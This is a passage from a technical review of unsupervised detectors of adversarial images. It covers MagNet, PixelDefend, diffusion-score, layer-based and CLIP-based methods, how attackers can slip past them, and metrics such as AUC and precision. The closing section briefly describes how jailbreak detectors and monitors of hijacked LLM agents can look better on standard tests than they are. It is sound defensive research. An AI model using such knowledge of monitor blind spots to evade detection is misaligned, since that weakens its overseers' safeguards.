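The smoothing filter averages 13 pixels in the shape of a cross. To limit blurring, the detector keeps either the rounded or the smoothed value of each pixel, whichever is closer to the original. It raises an alarm if the victim model gives the filtered copy a different label from the original.

This rule handles near-ties, because any change of label counts, however small the change in probability. But it gives the operator no threshold to adjust when there are too many false alarms.

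Larger changes are more likely to survive the filter. When Liang and colleagues doubled the FGSM budget on photographs from 1 brightness level to 2, the detection rate fell from 90% to 79%. Few-pixel attacks on digits should also escape detection. Digits have low entropy, so the detector only rounds them to two levels, and the 1-bit rounding results in *Feature Squeezing* suggest that this leaves such attacks intact. Liang and colleagues did not test any such attack.

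The detector is also not strictly unsupervised, because its designers used FGSM inputs to choose the entropy cut-offs, the number of intervals and the shape of the smoothing filter. It still detected DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner inputs, which they had not used in the design.

### Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder

Meng and Chen (2017) learn the filter from clean images in *MagNet* instead of designing it by hand. They use an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal representation and then rebuilds the image from it. Training minimises the mean squared difference between each clean image and its rebuilt copy. The autoencoder should then reproduce new clean images closely and do worse on images with unfamiliar patterns.

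MagNet's simplest test measures the reconstruction error,

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image. It flags the input if the error exceeds a threshold set on clean validation images. Meng and Chen allowed a false positive rate of 0.1% per detector on MNIST and 0.5% for this test on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they used two such detectors. One adds up the absolute errors (the L1 distance), and the other uses the L2 distance, which gives more weight to large errors in a few pixels.

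Small perturbations can pass this test even if the autoencoder removes them completely. Suppose a clean image has an L2 error of 1.5, the threshold is 2.5, and an attack changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.3. If the autoencoder returns the same copy as before, the error is at most 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, so the detector accepts the input. The dictionary check in Modular Robust Redundancy has the same weakness.

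MagNet's other test therefore compares what the victim model predicts before and after reconstruction. It measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),  M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(i) · log(P(i) / M(i)) over all classes i. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ more.

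When a prediction is very confident, its probability can barely move even if the logits change, so MagNet first divides the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40. Suppose reconstruction changes the logits from 20, 10 and 0 to 14, 10 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.99995 before and 0.982 after, a drop of less than 0.02. At a temperature of 10, the probability falls from 0.67 to 0.52, which is much easier to detect.

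If no test flags the input, MagNet passes the rebuilt image to the victim model instead of the original. In this role, the autoencoder is called a reformer. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), the detectors filter out large perturbations, and the reformer corrects the small ones that get past them.

MagNet's published figures are hard to compare with detection rates because Meng and Chen count an attack as stopped if MagNet either flags the input or classifies the rebuilt image correctly. Some of the attacks were also very weak. MagNet scored 100% against FGSM on MNIST, but the two attack budgets were so small that the undefended classifier was still right 96.8% and 91.1% of the time. The CIFAR-10 tests were harder and more informative. MagNet stopped 93.7% of L2 Carlini-Wagner attacks and 77.5% of the L0 version, while accuracy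 on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

Some adversarial inputs get past both MagNet's reformer and its detectors. As Meng and Chen raised the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the reformer became less effective before the detectors became fully effective, so overall performance dipped at mid-range settings, although it stayed above 80%. An attacker who knows nothing about MagNet could choose one of these settings by accident.

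*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that MagNet is less effective against EAD, an attack that keeps the L1 distance small. MagNet's good results against L2 attacks did not carry over to this other kind of small change, even though the attacker in those tests was unaware of MagNet.

A learned filter does not always catch more attacks than a fixed one. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet, which learns its filter, with feature squeezing, which uses fixed ones, at equal false positive rates. MagNet caught more of the successful attacks on MNIST (96% against 79%), but feature squeezing caught more on CIFAR-10 (62% against 50%).

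### Ranking an image by its likelihood

*PixelDefend* uses a generative model both to test an image and to clean it. The model, PixelCNN, learns from clean images to predict each value from the values before it, row by row. Multiplying these predictions gives the likelihood of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

A likelihood means little by itself, so the detector ranks it against those of the N training images. If T of them have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

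p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If only 249 of them are at least as unlikely as the new image, its p-value is 250 / 50,001, or about 0.005. An operator who flags every image with a p-value below 0.01 would reject this one and should expect to flag about 1% of clean images by mistake. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as the 1% estimate requires.

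The test worked best against FGSM, BIM and random noise. Flagging random noise is a drawback, because the noise barely affects the classifier and also occurs in ordinary photographs. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner inputs gave a weaker signal because their perturbations are smaller.

The test flags only low values, so it should miss changes that raise the likelihood, as smoothing may do. The researchers note that PixelCNN detects changes towards lower probability much more easily than those towards higher probability. A typicality test, which would also flag p-values near 1, could catch some of the missed inputs but would raise more false alarms.

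PixelDefend cleans an image one value at a time, replacing each with the value to which PixelCNN assigns the highest probability, within 16 brightness levels of the original on CIFAR-10. The victim model then classifies the result. Cleaning is slow, at 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card, and it lowered one classifier's accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. After cleaning, the p-values could barely distinguish DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner inputs from normal images, so a system that uses both cleaning and the p-value test has to run the test first.

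The researchers thought attacks on the complete system would be hard to find, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes one that cut the system's accuracy to 9%.

### Measuring the pull towards clean data

Recent detectors often use diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in clean images that have had different amounts of random noise added. These predictions also provide an estimate of the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the image would raise its probability density fastest. The vector's length, called the score norm, tends to be larger for images far from the clean data.

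The score is very sensitive to changes that clean images rarely contain. If images vary along some direction as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance v, the score in that direction is −x / v. Consider a change of 0.03 in two cases:

- Along a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.3, the score changes by 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33. Scores in this direction are typically about 3.3, so the change is hard to notice.
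- Along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the score changes by 0.03 / 0.0001 = 300, three times the typical size of 100.

Overall brightness is probably closer to the first case, and fine pixel noise to the second. This could explain how a score can reveal a perturbation people cannot see.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that a single score is unreliable. In a sample of ImageNet images, most clean ones had lower score norms than adversarial ones at the same noise level, but the two groups overlapped a lot. They therefore average the score over many noise levels t:

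S(x) = average over t of ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)

Here pₜ is the density of clean images after the model adds noise at level t. The average, called the expected perturbation score, is a vector with as many entries as the image, and it keeps both direction and length.

The detector computes S for the new image and for a stored set of clean images, then compares them using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets of points. For one new image y and n clean images xᵢ, the only part of the formula that depends on y is usually

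(2 / n) · Σ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)),  k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

A low value means that the new image's score is unlike those of clean images. This value is close to the density score of Feinman and colleagues, which also adds up similarities to stored images. However, the value here is computed from scores instead of latent features, and it does not depend on the victim model or its predicted class.

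Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem for data that follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σₓ². If γₜ is the share of the image that remains at level t and σₜ² is the variance of the noise, a perturbation ε shifts the average score at that level by

ε / (γₜ² · σₓ² + σₜ²)

The shift is proportional to ε, so fainter attacks should be harder to detect. Real images are far from Gaussian, and the theorem gives every direction the same variance, so it leaves out the contrast between brightness and fine noise. The experiments are better evidence, because in them the method outperformed earlier detectors against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

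Zhang and colleagues use a pre-trained diffusion model, but they replace the simple similarity function k with a "deep kernel" that must be trained. The detector is unsupervised only if this training uses no adversarial inputs.

The amount of computation is a serious drawback. The system can compute the scores of the stored images in advance, but each new image needs one pass through the diffusion network for every noise level. With 50 levels, that is 50 passes through a network that may be larger than the victim model. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) observes more generally that better detection often comes with slower inference.

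The same paper reports that even well-trained detectors struggle with adversarial images made by generative models. These images should be particularly hard for a score-based detector to catch, because a generator can produce a misleading image from the kinds of variation found in clean images, without the fine noise to which the score is most sensitive.

Diffusion models can also repair an input by adding noise to mask the perturbation and then removing the noise step by step. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without erasing the object. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) sets the amount for each input using the score norm, which estimates how far the input lies from clean data. Liang and colleagues used entropy for a similar purpose, but entropy measures how complex an image is.

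### Testing a batch with added noise

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues returned to less compute-intensive processing with USAD, a detector that doesn't need a diffusion model. USAD adds random noise to an image and records how the features in the victim model's second-to-last layer vary together. It also measures how widely the features of different images are spread. It then combines the two measurements to compare a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean images.

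To set the threshold, USAD mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and calculates the difference for each split. If the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones, USAD flags the batch. This limits false alarms to about 5% of batches if clean inputs during use come from the same distribution as the reference set. A harmless change, such as a camera's view going from day to night, can also trigger an alarm.

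Testing images in batches makes weak signals easier to detect, but older batch tests needed many images. In one experiment, an MMD-based test flagged 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. In batches of ten, USAD detected nearly every attack with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Zhou and colleagues also tested mixed batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial.

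An attacker who sends one adversarial image among hundreds of ordinary ones could still escape detection, because that image would barely affect the measurements for its batch. Even when USAD raises an alarm, it does not identify which images are adversarial. A batch-level alarm may be enough for an online service that can investigate a suspicious stream of requests, but not for a car approaching a single altered stop sign.

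## What can hidden layers and pretrained models reveal about an input?

A perturbation can be too faint to detect in the pixels, but it must change the network's answer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) argue in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that at least one layer must therefore turn features that resemble the correct class into features that resemble the wrong one. A detector that reads several layers can look for this switch, even if the last layer's features look normal.

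Modular Robust Redundancy needs retrained copies of the victim model to check features. Most alternatives use the victim's own layers, and some recent ones use a large pretrained model.

### Neighbours in every layer

Papernot and McDaniel store the latent features of every training image at every layer. For a new input, the method finds the 75 training images with the most similar features at each layer and looks up their labels. It measures similarity by the angle between feature vectors. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) points out that this is equivalent to using straight-line distance when all the vectors have length 1.

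For each possible label j, the method counts the neighbours with a different label and adds up the counts over all layers. Suppose an attacker has altered a stop sign so that a four-layer network answers "yield":

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "stop" | Neighbours labelled "yield" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

For "yield", the count is 70 + 55 + 15 + 0 = 140. For "stop", it is 7 + 25 + 63 + 75 = 170. The last layer matches a yield sign perfectly, and only the earlier layers reveal the attack.

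Clean images can also have many neighbours with different labels, especially in early layers, where neighbours may share a colour or texture rather than a class. The method therefore compares the count with those of a calibration set of clean, labelled images not used in training. If 10 of 1,000 calibration images have a count of at least 140 for their true label, Papernot and McDaniel's formula gives a p-value of 10 / 1,000, or 0.010. The formula in *PixelDefend* also counts the new input, which gives 11 / 1,001, or about 0.011. The *PixelDefend* formula never gives a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite calibration set could justify.

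The method returns the label with the highest p-value, and this p-value is the answer's credibility. "Stop" has a higher count than "yield", so its p-value can't be higher than that of "yield". The answer is therefore "yield", with a credibility of about 0.011. An operator who refuses every answer with a credibility below 0.05 would refuse this one, and should expect to refuse the answers for at most about 5% of clean signs.

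Unlike most detectors, this one checks the victim model's prediction and also replaces it. This had little effect on accuracy, which went from 93.4% to 93.6% on a set of traffic signs with 43 classes. The main drawback is storage. Early layers in these experiments have tens of thousands of activations, and at 20,000 per image, storing one layer's features for 50,000 training images takes a billion numbers.

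Inputs that aren't attacks can also have low credibility. Credibility was below 10% on rotated or shifted images and on images from unknown classes, while the networks' softmax confidence was 20% to 50%. This is useful for a general safety monitor, but low credibility is therefore only weak evidence of an attack.

### Rules for layers and for the steps between them

Neural-network invariant checking (*NIC*; Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapts two checks from software security, where a monitor checks that a program follows permitted paths and that its variables keep permitted values. In a network, a "value invariant" describes the normal activations of one layer, and a "provenance invariant" describes how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next.

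Both kinds use a one-class support vector machine, which learns a border around clean examples without needing examples of anything else. It scores a vector z by its similarity to some of the clean vectors zᵢ,

score(z) = Σ aᵢ · exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²)

where training sets the weights aᵢ and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. A vector lies outside the border if its score falls below a cut-off.

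Modelling two whole layers together would be impractical, since one layer in the experiments had 802,816 neurons. Ma and colleagues instead train a small classifier on each layer to predict the class from that layer alone, keeping the victim network's weights fixed. The provenance model then learns which pairs of predictions normally occur in neighbouring layers. In their example, the prediction might change from bat to bird between an early layer and the next, since both animals have wings, but a change from dog to bird would be suspicious.

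Ma and colleagues argue that different attacks break different invariants. Attacks like JSMA change a few pixels a lot, which tends to activate neurons that are unusual for the target class. FGSM changes many pixels slightly, which mainly shifts the activation values in the first few layers. This is a good reason to check both which neurons activate and what values they take, although an attacker who knows about the checks can try to satisfy both.

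The number of models is a drawback. According to *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a network with R hidden layers needs 2R − 1 invariants plus a final one-class model that combines their scores, so a network with 50 hidden layers needs 100 models. In their comparison of detectors, Aldahdooh and colleagues reduced large layers to 5,000 principal components. They also let up to 10% of clean training inputs fall outside the final model's border, which allows a fairly high false positive rate. Their description swaps the names of the two kinds of invariant, which can confuse readers of both papers.

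*NeuroTrace* (2026) extends provenance beyond neighbouring layers. It uses a graph to represent how activations evolve through a network, so a detector can use dependencies between layers that a check on one layer would miss.

### Classifiers that can refuse

Deep neural rejection (DNR) replaces the network's softmax confidence with a score that falls with distance from the training data. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) trains a support vector machine on each of three layers to predict the class, using the same kind of exponential similarity as NIC. Another support vector machine combines the three sets of class scores into a final score for each class. DNR rejects the input if no final score exceeds a threshold.

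Suppose the classifiers on the three layers favour "stop", "yield" and "yield". Clean signs rarely produce this combination, so it probably lies far from most of the combining classifier's training examples, and no class gets a high final score. Sotgiu and colleagues train the combining classifier on predictions for images that the three layer classifiers have not seen, because predictions for images they had seen would be unrealistically accurate. They set the threshold to reject 10% of clean inputs, so a busy service would reject many legitimate ones.

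Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, object that a classifier on unprocessed features is only another approximation of the victim model. Their detector, SFAD, first processes the outputs of the last three layers. For each layer, a small network passes the features through an autoencoder, enlarges and shrinks them, adds a noisy copy, and passes the result through a narrow block. Another classifier learns to predict the class from the three networks' outputs.

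Each of these classifiers also learns when to refuse, by minimising a loss of roughly this form:

average error on accepted inputs + λ · max(0, c − share accepted)²

Here c is the share of inputs the classifier should accept, and λ scales the penalty for accepting too few. If c is 0.9 and the classifier accepts 85% of inputs, the penalty is λ × 0.0025. Without this penalty, the classifier could lower its error by rejecting almost every input.

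SFAD combines three checks: whether its classifiers would refuse the input, whether the last classifier's confidence is low, and how that classifier's prediction compares with the victim's. The classifiers train only on clean data, so they learn to refuse clean images that are hard to classify. The method relies on adversarial inputs resembling these images, which seems less likely when an attack produces a confident wrong answer.

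Another way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run it several times with random hidden units switched off, as Feinman and colleagues did, and measure how much the output varies. Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, keep units with probabilities chosen to minimise this variation for each input. They expect the variation to fall more for clean images than for adversarial ones, so that fewer clean images exceed a given threshold. The method needs no extra training, but they support this assumption with experiments rather than a proof.

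### Gaussian mixtures, Mahalanobis distance and local dimension

Instead of training classifiers, a detector can describe each class's features with a probability distribution. The simplest choice is one Gaussian per class, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a feature vector z lies from the mean:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

In effect, this measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, with no correlation between them. If an attack shifts the features by 0.5 in both directions, that is a quarter of a standard deviation in the first and five in the second, so the distance is about 5, almost all of it from the second direction.

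One Gaussian describes a class badly if its features form separate groups. Suppose half the clean stop signs are daytime photographs with a feature value near −2, half are night photographs near 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has its highest density at 0, where there are almost no clean signs. A mixture gives each group its own Gaussian:

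p(z | class) = Σ wₖ · N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

The weights wₖ add up to 1, and here both are 0.5. The mixture's density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at either group's centre, so a detector would flag an input there. A mixture with more groups can fit the data more closely, but it has fewer images for estimating each covariance. A mixture with too many groups may reject ordinary new images.

Both descriptions can come from clean data alone, but the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and co-authors falls between supervised and unsupervised methods because it uses attacks to weight its layers. Later researchers do not always use it the same way. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* compares a version tuned separately for each attack with one that does not assume knowledge of the attack. Only the second is a fair comparison for an unsupervised detector.

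Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is on the same border. It uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an input to its k nearest clean neighbours:

LID = −1 / [(1/k) · Σ log(rⱼ / rₖ)]

where rₖ is the largest distance. If points fill a space of m dimensions evenly, the number within a distance r grows as rᵐ. In a high dimension, most neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the farthest one. Distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give a LID of about 3.5, whereas 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00 give about 23. Adversarial inputs tend to have the higher values, perhaps because an input away from the clean data sees all its neighbours at a similar distance.

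LID can be calculated without adversarial inputs, but the usual detector calculates it at many layers and combines the values with a regression trained on clean and adversarial examples. An engineer could instead use clean data to set a separate threshold for each layer. This would make the detector unsupervised, but it would lose the regression's information about which layers matter most.

### Small networks that tighten the classes

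*Pulling Back the Curtain* presents U-CAN, which, like the latent defenders in Modular Robust Redundancy, is meant to make each class's clean features form a tight cluster. U-CAN attaches small auxiliary networks to several layers of the victim and trains only these networks, using labelled clean images, so it doesn't require retraining a copy of the victim.

Each auxiliary network reduces the number of feature channels, averages over the positions in the image, and scales the result to length 1. The result is a point on a sphere, where training also places a centre for each class. The training loss, ArcFace, adds a margin m to the angle θ between an image's features and the correct centre. The image's probability of belonging to its class is then

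exp(s · cos(θ + m)) / [exp(s · cos(θ + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θⱼ)]

where the sum covers the other classes and s controls how sharply the probability responds to the angles.

Suppose an image lies 40° from the centre of its own class and 80° from the centre of the only other class, with s = 10. Without a margin, the probability assigned to its class is 0.997, so training barely moves the image. A margin of 0.5 radians (about 29°) increases the first angle to 69° in the loss. This lowers the probability to 0.87, so training keeps pulling the image towards its class centre.

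The designers then use clean validation images to select layers, preferring those where images are much more similar to their own centre than to the other centres. In the experiments, they attached 16 auxiliary networks to a ResNet-50 and 12 to a vision transformer, then used only those from a chosen layer onwards.

U-CAN needs another method to turn the new features into a decision. The paper presents it as an addition to existing detectors that use several layers, such as deep k-nearest neighbours or DNR. This makes it easy to adopt, but it can only be evaluated in combination with a detector.

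The paper argues that the new features respond more strongly to small changes such as adversarial perturbations, but they could also respond more strongly to harmless changes. Training with random zooms, rotations and brightness changes probably reduces this risk for those changes, but it protects less against fog or a scratched lens.

### Two statistics for a batch

USAD, the batch test by Zhou and colleagues, compares the victim's features for a batch with those for a clean reference set. Older batch tests mostly compare averages, which can agree even if one set of features is far more spread out. USAD therefore measures the spread directly:

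V = average k(f(x), f(x)) − average k(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the features of two different images, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features. The spread V is 1 minus the average similarity between images. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. The first statistic is the squared difference between them, 0.09. Because the difference is squared, features that are unusually close together also raise an alarm.

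The second statistic is based on how stable an image's features are under noise. USAD makes several noisy copies of each image and calculates the covariance of their features, a table of how the features vary together. It then compares the covariances in the batch with those in the reference set.

USAD collects the two statistics in a vector t and combines them as

T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t

where S describes how they vary together when both sets are clean. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, and it prevents two correlated statistics from counting the same evidence twice. The permutation test described earlier then sets the threshold for T.

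Combining statistics can weaken a strong signal. When only 20% of a batch of 50 was adversarial, the first statistic alone flagged 78% of batches, but the combined test flagged only 35%. USAD could also miss an attack that shifts the average features without changing their spread or stability. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a comparison of averages to catch such attacks, but they found that extra statistics do not always improve detection.

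### Asking a pretrained model about noise

CLIP, a model trained on large numbers of captioned images, turns an image and a phrase into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* uses CLIP to check an image for adversarial attacks without access to the victim model. Its detector, A4D, compares the image with ten phrases such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

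The detector calculates the ten similarities for 200 clean images and records the mean and standard deviation for each phrase. Principal component analysis then finds the direction v in which the standardised similarities vary most. The score of a new image is the projection of its standardised similarities onto v.

Suppose there are only two phrases, and clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to the first and 0.22 to the second, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. A new image has similarities of 0.23 and 0.26, which are 3 and 2 standard deviations above average. If v = (0.71, 0.71), the image's detection score is about 3.5. A typical clean image scores close to 0.

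The direction of greatest variation among clean images, v, would not obviously reveal attacks as well. It probably helps that all ten phrases describe some kind of corruption, so v may reflect how noisy an image looks to CLIP. If so, A4D is likely to flag a grainy night photograph too. Principal component analysis also does not determine the sign of v, so someone has to decide which end of the scale is suspicious.

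"Zero-shot" means that the detector needs no training on examples of attacks, but such examples did influence its design. The paper compares phrases on attacked images and shows that one phrase separates clean and adversarial images poorly, even though it is similar in meaning to two of the chosen phrases. It also compares ways of combining the similarities by how well they detect attacks. These small choices make the method slightly less independent of known attacks than its name suggests.

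### Vision-language models as victims

When the attacked model is itself a vision-language model, the detector can use the embeddings that the attacker is trying to change. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each new embedding with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean ones. It tests four scores: the average distance to the ten nearest neighbours, LID, Mahalanobis distance, and a kernel density like that of Feinman and colleagues.

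They argue that these scores should work particularly well because the embeddings of such models vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. An attack that adds variation in those other directions moves the embedding away from the surface that clean embeddings lie near. Their theorem states that, under certain assumptions, an adversarial embedding is on average farther from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is.

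A point off the surface is not necessarily farther from clean points, on average, than they are from each other. Suppose clean points lie evenly on a circle with radius 1. Two random points on it are 1.27 apart on average, but the centre is only 1 away from every point. The conclusion therefore depends on further assumptions, including that clean and adversarial embeddings follow Gaussian distributions.

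The prediction also fails in some of the paper's own tests. Some of the attacked models merge image and text information in separate layers, and one attack targets those layers. When this attack was used on a model called TCL, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.33 on one image set, meaning that adversarial images usually lay closer to their clean neighbours than clean images did. LID did much better, probably because the researchers also calculated it in the merging layers.

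GeoDetect judges one input at a time, but the version tested was supervised. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial inputs and used 80% of them to choose thresholds and train the LID regression. Thresholds for the other three scores could easily be set using only clean data.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on half a million images to reconstruct a vision-language model's internal activations. The autoencoder has 32,768 features but uses only 64 at a time, so each feature tends to respond to a fairly specific pattern.

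The detector, SAEgis, next needs to know which features respond to attacks. For each image, it scores a feature by

peak activation × log(1 + number of image positions where it is active)

A feature with a peak of 3 scores 9.1 if it is active at 20 positions and 2.1 if it is active at one. SAEgis averages these scores separately over 800 clean and 100 adversarial images, and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference between the two averages. To check a new image, it computes the average number of these features active per position and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

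SAEgis sets its threshold using only clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of 2%. But it is still supervised, because it uses attacks to decide what to count. The calibration set has only 100 clean images, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores.

The designers also tried an unsupervised alternative, flagging images that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. The reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and adversarial images. The autoencoder's features contained evidence of the attacks, but in this case clean data alone was not enough to find it.

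### Data requirements and the role of the pretrained model

| Detector | Clean data | Use of adversarial inputs | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | labelled training and calibration sets | none in training | single inputs |
| NIC | labelled training set | none in training | single inputs |
| DNR | labelled training set | none in training | single inputs |
| SFAD | labelled training set | none in training | single inputs |
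| U-CAN | labelled training set, plus data for the detector it supports | none in training | single inputs |
| A4D | 200 images | comparing phrases and ways to combine them | single inputs |
| USAD | unlabelled reference set | none in training | batches |
| GeoDetect | reference batch of 64 or 128 | setting thresholds, training the LID regression | single inputs |
| SAEgis | 500,000 images for the autoencoder, 900 for the detector | choosing features | single inputs |

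The main advantage of a pretrained model is that it captures information irrelevant to the victim model's task. A traffic-sign classifier, for example, may discard anything that doesn't help it tell signs apart, including how natural the image looks. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of pictures and descriptions, so A4D can work with 200 clean images instead of a whole labelled training set. A4D also works without the victim's weights, which would suit a company that buys image classification as an online service. Checking an image takes about 0.009 seconds on one graphics card.

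However, A4D cannot determine whether the victim has made a mistake. It may flag harmless noise that leaves the label "stop" unchanged, and it will miss a perturbation that causes the victim to make an error but barely changes CLIP's embedding. A detector that uses the victim's layers at least measures the victim itself.

The detector is also limited by CLIP's training. To rule out overlap between the test images and CLIP's training data, the paper includes a set of road-surface photographs published after CLIP. But these are still ordinary photographs, so the results provide little evidence about medical scans or radar images.

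CLIP can also be attacked, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CLIP-style models showed, and anyone can download its weights. An attacker who knows about the check can therefore optimise an image to fool both CLIP and the victim model. If many services used the same pretrained model and the same ten phrases, an attacker who found a way to evade the check on one service could reuse it on all the others.

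## How should the performance of detectors be compared?

Different papers on detectors report AUC, the detection rate at a chosen false positive rate, the share of batches flagged, or the share of attacks that failed. A detector can rank first on one measure and do badly on another, so which detector looks best can depend on the measure used.

### From scores to a curve

Suppose five clean images have suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial images have scores of 0.35, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the detector flags every image whose score reaches the threshold, the two rates are:

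| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under this curve. Here the curve's height is 0.5 up to a false positive rate of 0.2, 0.75 from 0.2 to 0.4, and 1 after that, so the AUC is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.85.

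AUC is also the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one adversarial and one clean image, which again gives 0.85.

AUC is useful because it does not require choosing a threshold first. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) uses it as the main measure for this reason, alongside the detection rate at 5% false positives. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also use AUC as the measure in their main results.

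### Equal AUC, different detectors

The average behind AUC includes many thresholds that no operator would use. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A gives 80% of adversarial inputs a higher score than any clean input, but cannot tell the other 20% from clean inputs at all.
- Detector B gives every adversarial input a higher score than 90% of clean inputs, but a lower score than the remaining 10%.

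Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.90. At a false positive rate of 1%, A detects 80% of attacks and B detects none, because B scores the top 1% of clean inputs higher than every attack.

Another common measure, FPR95, ranks B above A instead. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) defines it as the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of positives. FPR95 is 75% for A and 10% for B. A suits a service that can tolerate few false alarms, and B suits one that must catch nearly every attack.

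AUC can be just as misleading for real detectors. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. For one family of jailbreaks, the detection rate rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. With another language model, the detection rate for the same family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the sample of reference data, while the overall AUC changed relatively little.

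These two papers concern text, but the same thing can happen with images. If many attacks have nearly the same score, a small shift in the threshold can change whether the detector catches or misses all of them.

### When attacks are rare

Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate depends on how common attacks are, but the share of alarms that are real does. This share is the precision. If a fraction π of inputs is adversarial, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate, then

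precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service receives one million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 90 attacks and raises 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false alarms. Only 90 of its 50,085 alarms, or about 0.18%, are real. Lowering the false positive rate helps a great deal if the detection rate can stay at 90%:

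| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, as *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* does. On such a test set, the detector with 5% false positives would have a precision of 95%. The F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, is misleading in the same way. Accuracy is even more misleading, because on the million inputs a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, while the one that catches 90 attacks is 95% accurate.

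*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that monitor AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. Precision depended as much on the kinds of harmless cases in the test as on the share of attacks, so a test set of easy clean images can also make a detector look better than it is.

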